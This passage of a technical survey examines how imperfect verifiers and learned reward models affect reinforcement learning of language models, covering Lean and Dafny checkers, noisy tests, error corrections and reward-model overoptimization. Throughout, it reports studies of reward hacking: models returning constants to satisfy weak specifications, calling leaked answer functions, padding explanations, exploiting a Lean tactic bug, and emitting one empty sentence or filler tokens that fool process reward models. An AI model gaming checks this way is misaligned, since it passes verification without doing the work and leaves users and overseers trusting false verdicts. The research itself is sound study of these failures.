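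In these tasks, a checker's rejection is good evidence of a mistake, but its acceptance is weak evidence that the answer is correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls such checkers one-sided. In its measurements, public test cases caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs, while constraint checks on a set of logic puzzles caught only 35% to 56% of wrong answers. Jha and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future research, so their term "sound" describes some of the tools more accurately than it describes the rewards.

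### Bugs in the checker

A bug in a Lean tactic can't make Lean accept a false theorem as long as the kernel checks every finished proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes two ways the software around the kernel has undermined this protection.

The first was a bug in a search tactic. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, the tactic could report success even though the kernel had not checked a complete proof, and Lean didn't show its usual warning about unfinished proofs. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 contained this fault, one on MiniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

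The second is an optional tactic that proves a statement by compiling and running code. A proof that uses it is only as reliable as the whole compiler, which is far larger than the kernel, and compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. The remedy is to ban the tactic during training and list the axioms each proof depends on. The Lean community has released a separate evaluator, comparator, that does both. Comparator doesn't cover faults like the one in the search tactic, so a training program also needs an up-to-date version of Lean.

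A rare bug matters more in training than in everyday use. A mathematician may never trigger it, and would probably be suspicious of a proof that worked too easily. A training program samples a huge number of proofs and makes the model more likely to produce ones like those accepted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three faulty proofs show that a prover can run into a bug its developers didn't know about, but they are weak evidence that provers will exploit every such loophole.

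### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

A more common problem is a theorem whose formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, including MiniF2F and ProofNet. The versions contain about 10,000 problems, and the checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the defect was certain, for example because the check found a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction among its assumptions.

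These figures aren't error rates. The versions overlap, so one faulty problem can count several times, and 208 of the 398 certain defects come from a single benchmark, ProverBench. Many of the other warnings only mark places where a mistake is likely.

Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, and any number divided by 0 as 0. A formula can therefore look right but mean something different than it would in a textbook. Other defects come from incomplete translation. For example, one problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases of equality, but its Lean version contains only the inequality.

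Sometimes the original problem is wrong. ProverBench includes a problem about integers that satisfy x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It defines u as y − 2x and gives the solutions as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The formula has x and u swapped. With u + x√3 instead, n = 1 gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16.

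Defects in problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty problems by hand. Two provers had solved none of the original versions, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Repairing ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

In training, an impossible theorem would only waste computing time, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of failures. If a theorem is too weak, however, the model would earn full reward for a valid proof of something other than the intended result. Such a mismatch has already occurred outside training, when Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that the Lean version was weaker than Erdős had intended.

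When a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, the translation becomes part of the checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a system that translates answers to maths problems into Lean and then tries to prove them. Lean checked every proof, but only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right. An unsound reward can evidently still be good enough in some cases, since training with this system worked about as well as training with known answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 for one model.

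### Specification hacking in Dafny

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a May 2026 MIT master's thesis by Max Tan, used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for specifications derived from APPS problems. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. The thesis calls this "verified reward", but programs that compiled without verifying also earned partial credit, so the figure isn't the share of programs that verified.

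Tan then read the model's programs for five held-out tasks that the training software had logged at every checkpoint. They were short, and they changed less and less as training went on. There were three causes:

- Some specifications were too weak. One task asked for a packing algorithm, but its postcondition required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned a constant.
- Some specifications contained the answer. To state the required result, the author had defined a function that computed it, and the model simply called that function.
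- The partial credit favoured programs that compiled, whether or not they verified.

This is *specification hacking*, earning reward by satisfying a specification in a way its author didn't intend. Dafny's verdicts were correct throughout, because the constant did satisfy the postcondition.

Weak specifications and leaked answers cause different problems. A weak specification can accept a program that returns a constant, and a user who trusted the verdict would have a program that doesn't work. When the answer is leaked, a program that calls the leaked function can be right every time, but the model earns the reward without having to work out an algorithm, so the task teaches it little about programming.

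Five tasks show that specification hacking occurred but not how common it was. Tan's next step gives a rough indication. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 2,334 Dafny tasks, including the original 677, on difficulty, how well the specification matched the problem, and how much of the answer it leaked. Filtering on these grades kept 1,149 tasks, including 29% of those from APPS and 58% of the rest. The filter also removed tasks for being too easy, and the grades are one language model's opinion, so the 71% of APPS tasks it removed didn't necessarily all have faulty specifications.

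| Training | Measure on held-out tasks | Before | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, APPS tasks, one attempt | Average reward | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| 7B model, filtered tasks, one attempt | Average reward | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| 30B model, filtered tasks, up to four attempts | Share verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The much lower rewards on the filtered tasks suggest that easy or faulty specifications accounted for a lot of the first run's success. How much is unclear, because Tan also changed the task sources and the model's answer format. In the second run, the reward also fell on the training tasks, from 19.7% at the best checkpoint to 9.0% at the last, so the decline on held-out tasks wasn't simply overfitting.

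The thesis summarises its final improvement as a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%. This compares a small model's average reward after one attempt with a larger model's verified share after up to four. The larger model's own rise, from 5.4% to 31.1%, is a better measure of what training achieved.

The larger model's training also penalised any program that changed the specification or told Dafny to skip part of the proof. These penalties, and the similar audit by Ma and colleagues, check the output against the original specification, but they can't detect flaws in the specification itself.

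Benchmark files can create a similar gap in Lean. Authors often mark an unproved theorem with a placeholder, and Lean then lets other proofs cite the theorem as if it were proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a newer keyword, `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without letting other proofs cite it.

### What a rejection means

Soundness guarantees nothing about the outputs a verifier rejects. Only a complete verifier, which accepts everything that satisfies the specification, guarantees that rejected outputs are wrong. No verifier for a general programming language can be sound, complete and certain to finish, so practical tools sometimes fail to verify correct programs. Earlier examples were `CountTo` without its invariant and the valid Lean proofs that exceeded Kim and Yun's time limit.

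The tools that Ammanamanchi and colleagues used to audit benchmarks have the same limitation. They warn about a division unless they can prove that the divisor isn't zero, so they sometimes warn about a safe division because the automatic prover misses the reason it's safe. On ProverBench, having a language model review the warnings reduced them from 427 to 277 without discarding any that the researchers had confirmed.

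Simpler checkers also reject correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that marks 12/36 wrong when the expected answer is 1/3. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the maths answers accepted by rule-based checkers are correct, but that these checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

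A verifier can withhold reward from a correct output (a false rejection) or reward a wrong one (a false acceptance). How much either kind of error harms training depends on whether the errors are random.

### When errors are random

An error is random if it doesn't depend on anything about the output except whether the output is right. Suppose a checker accepts wrong programs with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, a wrong program earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b. The difference is

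J = 1 − a − b

A checker that accepts 90% of right programs and 20% of wrong ones has a Youden's J of 0.7, the difference between the two rates. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so training responds to this difference.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a simplified mathematical model of GRPO to work out how J affects training. If J is positive, the language model improves, and noise only slows its learning. If J is 0, the reward contains no information and the model learns nothing. If J is negative, wrong programs earn more on average and training makes the model worse. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise, training switched from improving the model to making it worse at J = 0, as predicted.

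GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the kind of error matter too. In Rad and colleagues' formula, the average advantage of right outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation. The formula gives these gaps:

| Model's success rate | Perfect checker | 10% of wrong outputs accepted | 10% of right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.34 |
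| 80% | 2.50 | 2.34 | 2.00 |

J is 0.9 in all four cases with errors. But false acceptances shrink the gap more on problems that the model usually gets wrong, because there are more wrong outputs for the checker to accept. False rejections shrink it more on problems that the model usually gets right.

This may partly explain why experiments disagree about which error is worse. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks after training with a clean checker, 47.8 when the checker rejected 10% of right answers, and 46.8 when it accepted 10% of wrong ones. According to a later study with an exact reward, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false rejections did more harm on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

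*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tried 25 combinations of error rates on programming tasks. The best average test score during training was 0.878 with 5% false rejections and 50% false acceptances, and 0.896 with the two rates swapped. The paper warns against concluding that false acceptances are generally worse, partly because swapping the rates also changes the checker's overall accuracy unless half the programs are right. These runs also used only one random seed.

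Models can often learn despite a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker gave the opposite reward on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But in the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed. That error rate corresponds to a J of 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

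The prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning is also doubtful in practice. In the GSM8K experiment, sampling more attempts per prompt didn't recover the accuracy lost to noise. The prediction assumes unlimited training time and no penalty for drifting from the original model, but real training stops at some point and often includes such a penalty.

### Correcting for known error rates

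If the error rates are known, the training program can adjust the reward. Cai and colleagues derive a *backward* correction that makes the average reward equal to the true one. The standard way to do this is to replace the observed reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, an accepted program gets a reward of about +1.14 and a rejected one about −0.29. A correct program then gets 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, or 1 on average, and a wrong one gets 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29, or 0 on average. The verifier's errors cancel out over many samples, though any single verdict can still be wrong. When J is close to 0, dividing by it makes the rewards very noisy.

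GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so the program has to apply it after normalising. A second, *forward* correction needs only the rate of false rejections. Cai and colleagues estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. Models learned faster with the forward correction, and training stayed stable under heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers instead of artificial noise.

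Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right and are otherwise random. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) makes the same assumption and uses a small set of questions with known answers to estimate one pair of error rates for all questions. A weak specification doesn't fit this assumption. For example, it might accept every program that returns a constant and classify all others correctly, and a single average rate would hide that pattern.

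### When the same error repeats

Formal verifiers mostly make *systematic* errors, which depend on some feature of the output. They apply fixed rules, so if a specification is too weak to exclude a wrong program, they accept that program every time. The model can learn to produce whatever triggers the error, and averaging over more samples won't remove it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared several such errors on sums of decimal numbers. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add artificial errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy. They found three patterns:

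- **False rejections of a particular answer format delayed learning.** The models stopped using the format and then improved almost as usual.
- **False acceptances of nearly correct answers stopped progress early.** By about step 50, almost every answer earned the full reward, so there was little left to learn from. The models stayed at the accuracy they had reached.
- **False acceptances of any answer containing a chosen word had effects that depended on the word.** With "Certainly", one model added the word to otherwise sensible solutions, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With "python", it began to write imitation code followed by made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker.

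The rate of false acceptance at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. It was very low in the run that collapsed, because the model rarely used the word before training rewarded it. Egashira and colleagues also found that, for one error pattern, accepting mistakes on only one side of the right answer caused collapse, while accepting them on both sides, which produced more errors, only stopped progress.

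Artificial errors may be easier to exploit than real ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. Each problem originally had about three tests, and a later project added about 105 more. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 problems, with five runs per group, and based rewards on the original tests for one group and the added tests for the other. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including how large a difference would count as harm.

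The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but models trained with the stronger tests did only 0.2 points better on new problems. The statistical upper limit on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point threshold Zhang had set. Two other model families showed similarly small differences.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs in the main experiment that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the added ones. Only 48% were really wrong, so even the stronger tests were an imperfect standard. In the rest, an added test was faulty, used an input the problem didn't allow, expected a different convention, or hit a time or memory limit, or the evidence was unclear.

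The share of rewards that went to such programs didn't grow during training, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing errors through without causing new ones. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer training might produce a different result.

These results may differ from those in the Dafny thesis because the Dafny shortcuts were easier to reuse. In the group of MBPP errors that recurred most often, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. A Dafny model that learns to look for a leaked function or return a constant can do the same on many tasks. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

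### Training with an exact reward alongside a flawed one

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a flawed reward while measuring the true reward of every output. The model had to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request by naming which of the request's ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered.

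One flawed checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. This works like a sound check of an incomplete specification, since the features really are enough, but nothing in the check discourages naming irrelevant ones. Before training, the model's explanations had an average true score of 0.731. These are the scores after 150 steps, with two numbers where there were two runs:

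| Checker during training | True score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Named features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Decision is right, explanation ignored | 0.714 |
| One rule of the system missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| 5% random error on each feature | 0.821 |
| 15% random error on each feature | 0.678, 0.648 |

With the incomplete check, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The model's final explanations scored 0.940 on average under this check, but their true score had fallen to 0.667. When only the decision was checked, every attempt soon received the full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

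The checker with a missing rule gave many wrong scores but did no clear harm, because it usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones. This ranking is the condition on the reward rule from the start of the section, and here it mattered more than the accuracy of each score. A 15% chance of error on each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations, which may explain why the random errors look more damaging here than in other studies.

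Arunkumar and colleagues call a checker *optimistic* if it scores outputs above their true value on average. For the same amount of misranking, optimistic checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones in the first experiment and 3.2 times as much in a second, though both figures are highly uncertain. In all ten repeat runs with other set-ups, the incomplete check led to a lower true score than exact training, but the difference was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The task did not involve proofs or code.

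### Finding the errors before training

Researchers can detect flawed checkers before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues ran each checker on pairs of explanations with known true scores and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher. The incomplete check did so 21% of the time and the decision-only check 50%, which is no better than chance. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and noted which problems had tests that accepted faulty ones. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs on those problems failed the stronger tests, compared with 2% on the others.

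Both audits need a more accurate checker for comparison, at least on a sample. For a formal specification, this could be a set of independent tests run on the verified programs. Such tests would have exposed the Dafny program that returned a constant, but not the programs that called a leaked function, because their answers could be right.

A more accurate checker can also help during training even if it is too slow to use at every step. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues found that switching to an exact checker every ten steps was enough to turn early stalls into delays. Preventing collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the models kept producing the feature that triggered the error.

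The review found no method shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The evidence is also limited because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a version of Qwen, and models differ in which shortcuts they find. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers first trained six models on examples that included a few cases of cheating. Two Qwen models then cheated during reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B and the others did so rarely or never.

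## How learned reward models differ

A checker needs a rule to apply, and nobody can write one for much of what people want from a language model. For example, no program can verify that a letter of condolence is tactful or that an explanation suits a ten-year-old. For such qualities, researchers train a neural network on examples of human judgement and use its predictions as the reward.

### From comparisons to a score

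Raters usually compare outputs instead of marking them, since one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Each training example is a prompt with two outputs, one of which a rater preferred. A ranking of four outputs provides six such pairs. The reward model reads the prompt with one output at a time and returns a single number for each. If output A scores a and output B scores b, the *Bradley-Terry* formula predicts how often raters will prefer A:

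P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the network to give raters' choices a higher probability. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. If the network scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The gradient with respect to the score gap is also larger in magnitude after a wrong prediction, 0.73 compared with 0.27.

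Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. An output that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily good or correct, since it may only be the best of several bad ones. GRPO removes any added constant by subtracting the group's average, but the formula still allows a program with a syntax error to score higher than a working one.

The formula also assumes that one scale fits all raters. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap in score is about 1, so the formula predicts that 88% prefer A to C, even if the actual share is different. A prediction of 73% could also describe either a small difference that everyone sees or a lasting disagreement in which 27% of people want something else. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

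### Two separate choices

Jha and colleagues contrast RLHF, where a learned model gives one score to the whole output, with RLSF, where a tool's report leads to a score for each token. This comparison changes two things at once. One is where the reward comes from, a trained network or a program with fixed rules. The other is how finely the training program divides it. Researchers can combine these choices in four ways:

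| | One reward for the whole output | Rewards for parts of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Preference model in RLHF | Process reward model, as in VeriGate |
| Checked | RLVR, as in *DeepSeek-R1* | RLSF, or Lean's verdicts on tactics |

So a sparse reward is not a reason to reject learned models in general, and a dense reward can still be unsound. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) makes the same distinction for step rewards. A process reward model predicts whether a step is correct, so it has the weaknesses of any learned reward, while a programmatic check tests the step against a stated condition.

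Reward models can also learn from sources other than human preferences. A network can be trained on a checker's labels to predict whether a program will pass its tests, but its scores are still predictions. Other methods combine a checker with a learned model. CodeRL, for example, took the outcome from tests and used a learned critic to distribute it over the tokens.

### Learned rewards for spans, steps and tokens

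Researchers have found several ways to train a network to score parts of an output. They differ mainly in where the labels come from.

**Human labels on spans.** In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark the faults in long answers to questions. The team then trained a separate reward model for each of three types of fault. One scored parts of sentences for irrelevance and repetition, another scored whole sentences for false statements, and the third scored whole answers for omissions. Omissions needed a score for the whole answer, as they did in RLSF's chemistry tasks.

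This reward produced better answers than a preference model did, but the two came from different annotations, so the comparison has the same weakness as RLSF's C++ experiment. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues better isolates the effect of reward placement. One training run rewarded the finished text using an existing classifier's toxicity rating, and the other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered that rating. The sentence rewards add up to the total change in the rating, so both runs gave an output the same total reward apart from a constant. The run with sentence rewards learned faster and ended with less toxic text.

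In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of solutions to MATH problems. They trained a process reward model on these judgements and used it to pick the best of 1,860 solutions per problem. It picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. They did not use its scores to train a policy.

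The labels proved less reliable than they looked. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of them are wrong. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that a later project discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because the annotators disagreed too much.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced human annotators with rollout estimates. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the label is 0.75. A process reward model then learns to predict these labels.

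In the earlier Game of 24 puzzle, SymPy accepts the dead-end step 13 + 9 = 22, while a rollout estimate for it would be 0. Rollouts can therefore detect bad choices that a check of each step misses. But they measure how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. A correct step gets an estimate of 0 if the model can't finish the problem, and a false step can get a high one if the model later corrects it or reaches the right answer by luck.

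The labels also take a lot of compute to produce. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 extra completions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes comparisons in which automatic labels were still worse than labels from people or a language model judge. It also reports that keeping only the labels on which different methods agree made them more reliable.

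When a reward model scores each step, the scores also have to be combined. Adding them up can reward a long mediocre solution more than a short good one, as described earlier. *Stop Summation* (2025) instead credits each step with the lowest score from that point on. In its experiments, training on sums collapsed almost immediately, while training on minimums reached about the same accuracy as training on checked answers in 30% of the training steps.

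**Attention weights.** *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides a preference model's score among the tokens without needing new labels. The model computes its score by giving each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the method gives each token a share of the score in proportion to its weight. If the score is 2 and a token has 10% of the weight, the token gets 0.2. The shares add up to the original score, so the same output remains the best. Chan and colleagues found that training became faster and more stable.

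A large weight means the score depended heavily on a token, not that the token was good. All the shares also have the same sign as the total, so if a bad answer scores −2, its one excellent sentence gets a negative share, possibly the most negative.

**Implicit rewards.** PRIME, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, can give positive and negative rewards within one output. It starts with two copies of a language model and trains only one of them. The reward for a token is

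β × log [ P(token in the trained copy) / P(token in the fixed copy) ]

where β is a small constant. Training adjusts the first copy so that the sum of these rewards over an output predicts whether the final answer is correct. With β = 0.05, a token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets about +0.03, and one that falls from 0.4 to 0.1 gets about −0.07. Nobody labels any steps. But only the sum has to fit the data, so an individual token's reward may be wrong.

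Because PRIME needs only final answers as labels, its reward model can keep learning from the policy's newest outputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the PRIME experiments showed that a fixed process reward model loses accuracy during reinforcement learning because the policy's outputs become less and less like those the reward model learned from.

### What happens when a policy optimises a learned score

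Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this problem for preference models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because people couldn't rate enough outputs for such an experiment, the team used a large reward model in their place to label training data for much smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the small models. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which they treated as the ground truth, rose at first and then fell.

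For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the true improvement:

d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to its starting level at d = 7.4. With larger reward models, the peak came at a larger d but didn't disappear.

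Process reward models have the same problem, even though they score each step. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of open models, Skywork and Qwen, in three increasingly demanding ways.

They began by editing solutions. Rewording a solution or making it longer or shorter changed its average score by 0.04 or less, so these models have largely overcome the preference for long answers that affected older reward models. Real defects had a less consistent effect. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered the average score by only 0.32 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. (The paper's text and its table of averages disagree about which of the two coped better.)

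Next, the team searched for meaningless strings of tokens that raise the score of a wrong solution. Adding 100 tokens, mostly words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions not used in the search. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's didn't rise.

Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with GRPO, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, which had resisted the token search, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0. The policy had learned to write only one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model is designed to find the first wrong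 step, and this sentence contains no mistake.

The low accuracy alone proves little, since AIME is very hard for a model of this size and no run used a checked reward for comparison. The rising scores are stronger evidence. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the Skywork-trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so 43% of the gain came from style, and the rest may not reflect better mathematics either.

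The Qwen result also shows that an ordinary evaluation can reveal little about a reward model. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) makes this point about the usual tests, which measure whether a model finds errors and ranks right solutions above wrong ones. The solutions in those tests are not written to score highly with the model.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models for software repair that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as rewards for training, one produced steady improvement and the other led to collapse. The one that produced steady improvement was more likely to score a successful attempt above a failed one across the whole range, not just at the top. It was also three times better calibrated, so its scores were closer to the real chance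 of success.

Policies exploit checkers too, as the Dafny programs that returned a constant showed. But once somebody notices that a postcondition is too weak, they can rewrite it and close that loophole permanently. A learned reward model is harder to repair. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted some empty or meaningless answers. Further training on the phrases that fooled it cut the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse they had caused. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

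### Learned and checked rewards in the same experiment

Neither Jha and colleagues nor Kim and Yun trained a model on a learned reward for comparison. Researchers have made direct comparisons for ordinary programming, but with a single reward for each output.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained the same models on 24,000 programming problems with four different rewards. These are the average percentages of correct programs over four benchmarks:

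| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Passing all tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| General preference model | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| Earlier reward model for code | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |

The general preference model was a clearly worse reward signal than tests, by 7.7 points for the smaller policy. CodeScaler, also a learned model, was better than tests for both policies.

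The difference probably lies in CodeScaler's training data. Zhu and colleagues first trained a policy with tests and kept the programs it wrote during training. They then applied the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of these programs, treating one that passed every test as preferred to one that failed. CodeScaler therefore learned from test results on programs like those it would later score. Its reward also includes a formal check. Code that doesn't parse gets 0, and the training program converts every other score r to log(1 + e^r), which is always positive, so the reward has a minimum that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't provide.

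Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead over tests to its finer scores, which can rank a nearly correct program above the others even when every program in a group fails. CodeScaler can also score programs for problems without tests. Training with it on 44,000 problems, including synthetic ones, raised the smaller policy to 39.6% without running any tests. Training with the general preference model on the same problems reached 31.0% before collapsing.

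*SWE-RM* compares the two sources on a harder task, in which an agent repairs faults in real software projects. Its reward model learned from attempts that tests had labelled as successful or failed, and it returns a number between 0 and 1. These are the percentages of tasks solved after training on each reward:

| Reward | SWE-Bench Live | SWE-Bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-Bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
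|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Learned | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Both | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Learned, poorly calibrated | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Learned scores and tests worked about equally well, and combining them worked better than using either alone. On SWE-Bench Verified, the main benchmark, the combination solved 54.8% of the 500 tasks and tests alone solved 51.8%, a difference of 15 tasks. With the learned score alone, the agent improved quickly at first but levelled off sooner.

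The combined reward for a successful attempt is 1 plus its learned score, while a failed attempt receives only its learned score. An unfinished attempt loses another 0.5. A failed attempt can therefore never earn more than a successful one. The learned score matters mainly for comparing failures with failures and successes with successes, which tests alone can't distinguish. It can still be wrong in these comparisons, so a policy could learn to fail in ways that receive high learned scores.

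Training a network on test results is an older idea. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers worried that some of their problems had too few tests, so they trained a reward model on the test results. It clearly outperformed the raw results as a reward signal on their own programming benchmarks. The next year, the company returned to rule-based rewards for *DeepSeek-R1*. Both decisions are reasonable, because a network can compensate for a weak set of tests, but longer training gives the policy more opportunity to find the network's own faults.

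None of these experiments compares learned and checked rewards for individual tokens or steps. The closest is VeriGate, where learned step scores helped only as a fallback. It is still unknown whether a compiler's line numbers work better than a network's predictions about the same lines.

### What each source costs and covers

A low score from a learned model is hard to dispute because it comes without a reason. If a preference model scores an answer −0.4, the only way to test that score is to ask more people. By contrast, when a compiler rejects line 3 because of an undeclared name, a programmer can read the line and see whether the compiler is right. An auditor can read a checker's rules and specification but can only sample a network's scores, and the sample may miss the network's mistakes.

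Some newer reward models explain their verdicts. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trains a model to write out its reasoning about every step before it gives a verdict, so a person can see where the model went wrong. Such models may be easier to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which simple tricks fooled text-generating verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that return only a score stayed robust.

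Whether a checker or a learned reward model is faster depends on the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends checked rewards wherever a task allows them because they take very little compute and return the same result every time. This is true of comparing two numbers, but running a software project's tests in a sandbox is much slower, and a learned model can be faster. When choosing the best of several finished programs, CodeScaler took about a tenth of the time of a method that generated and ran tests. The preparation also differs, since a checker needs tests, reference answers or formal specifications, and a learned model needs thousands of labelled examples.

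*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends relying on code execution where it takes few resources and adding learned scores where results are too rare to learn from. It also advises checking that a learned score rises and falls with actual success.

The clearest advantage of learned reward models is that they can score tasks that formal verifiers can't check. Bhat's step checks leave out summarisation and open-ended writing because the quality of such text is a matter of judgement. Helpfulness, tone and most informal argument are also matters of judgement. For all of these, a learned reward is usually the only one available, and Ouyang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3 showed that learned rewards can work well.

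Rule-based checkers can fail even on questions that have right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers recognise only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, because people can phrase the same answer in many ways. One alternative uses the probability that the policy assigns to the words of the reference answer. In a comparison with human labels, this measure scored about 0.90 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while a rule-based checker scored 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

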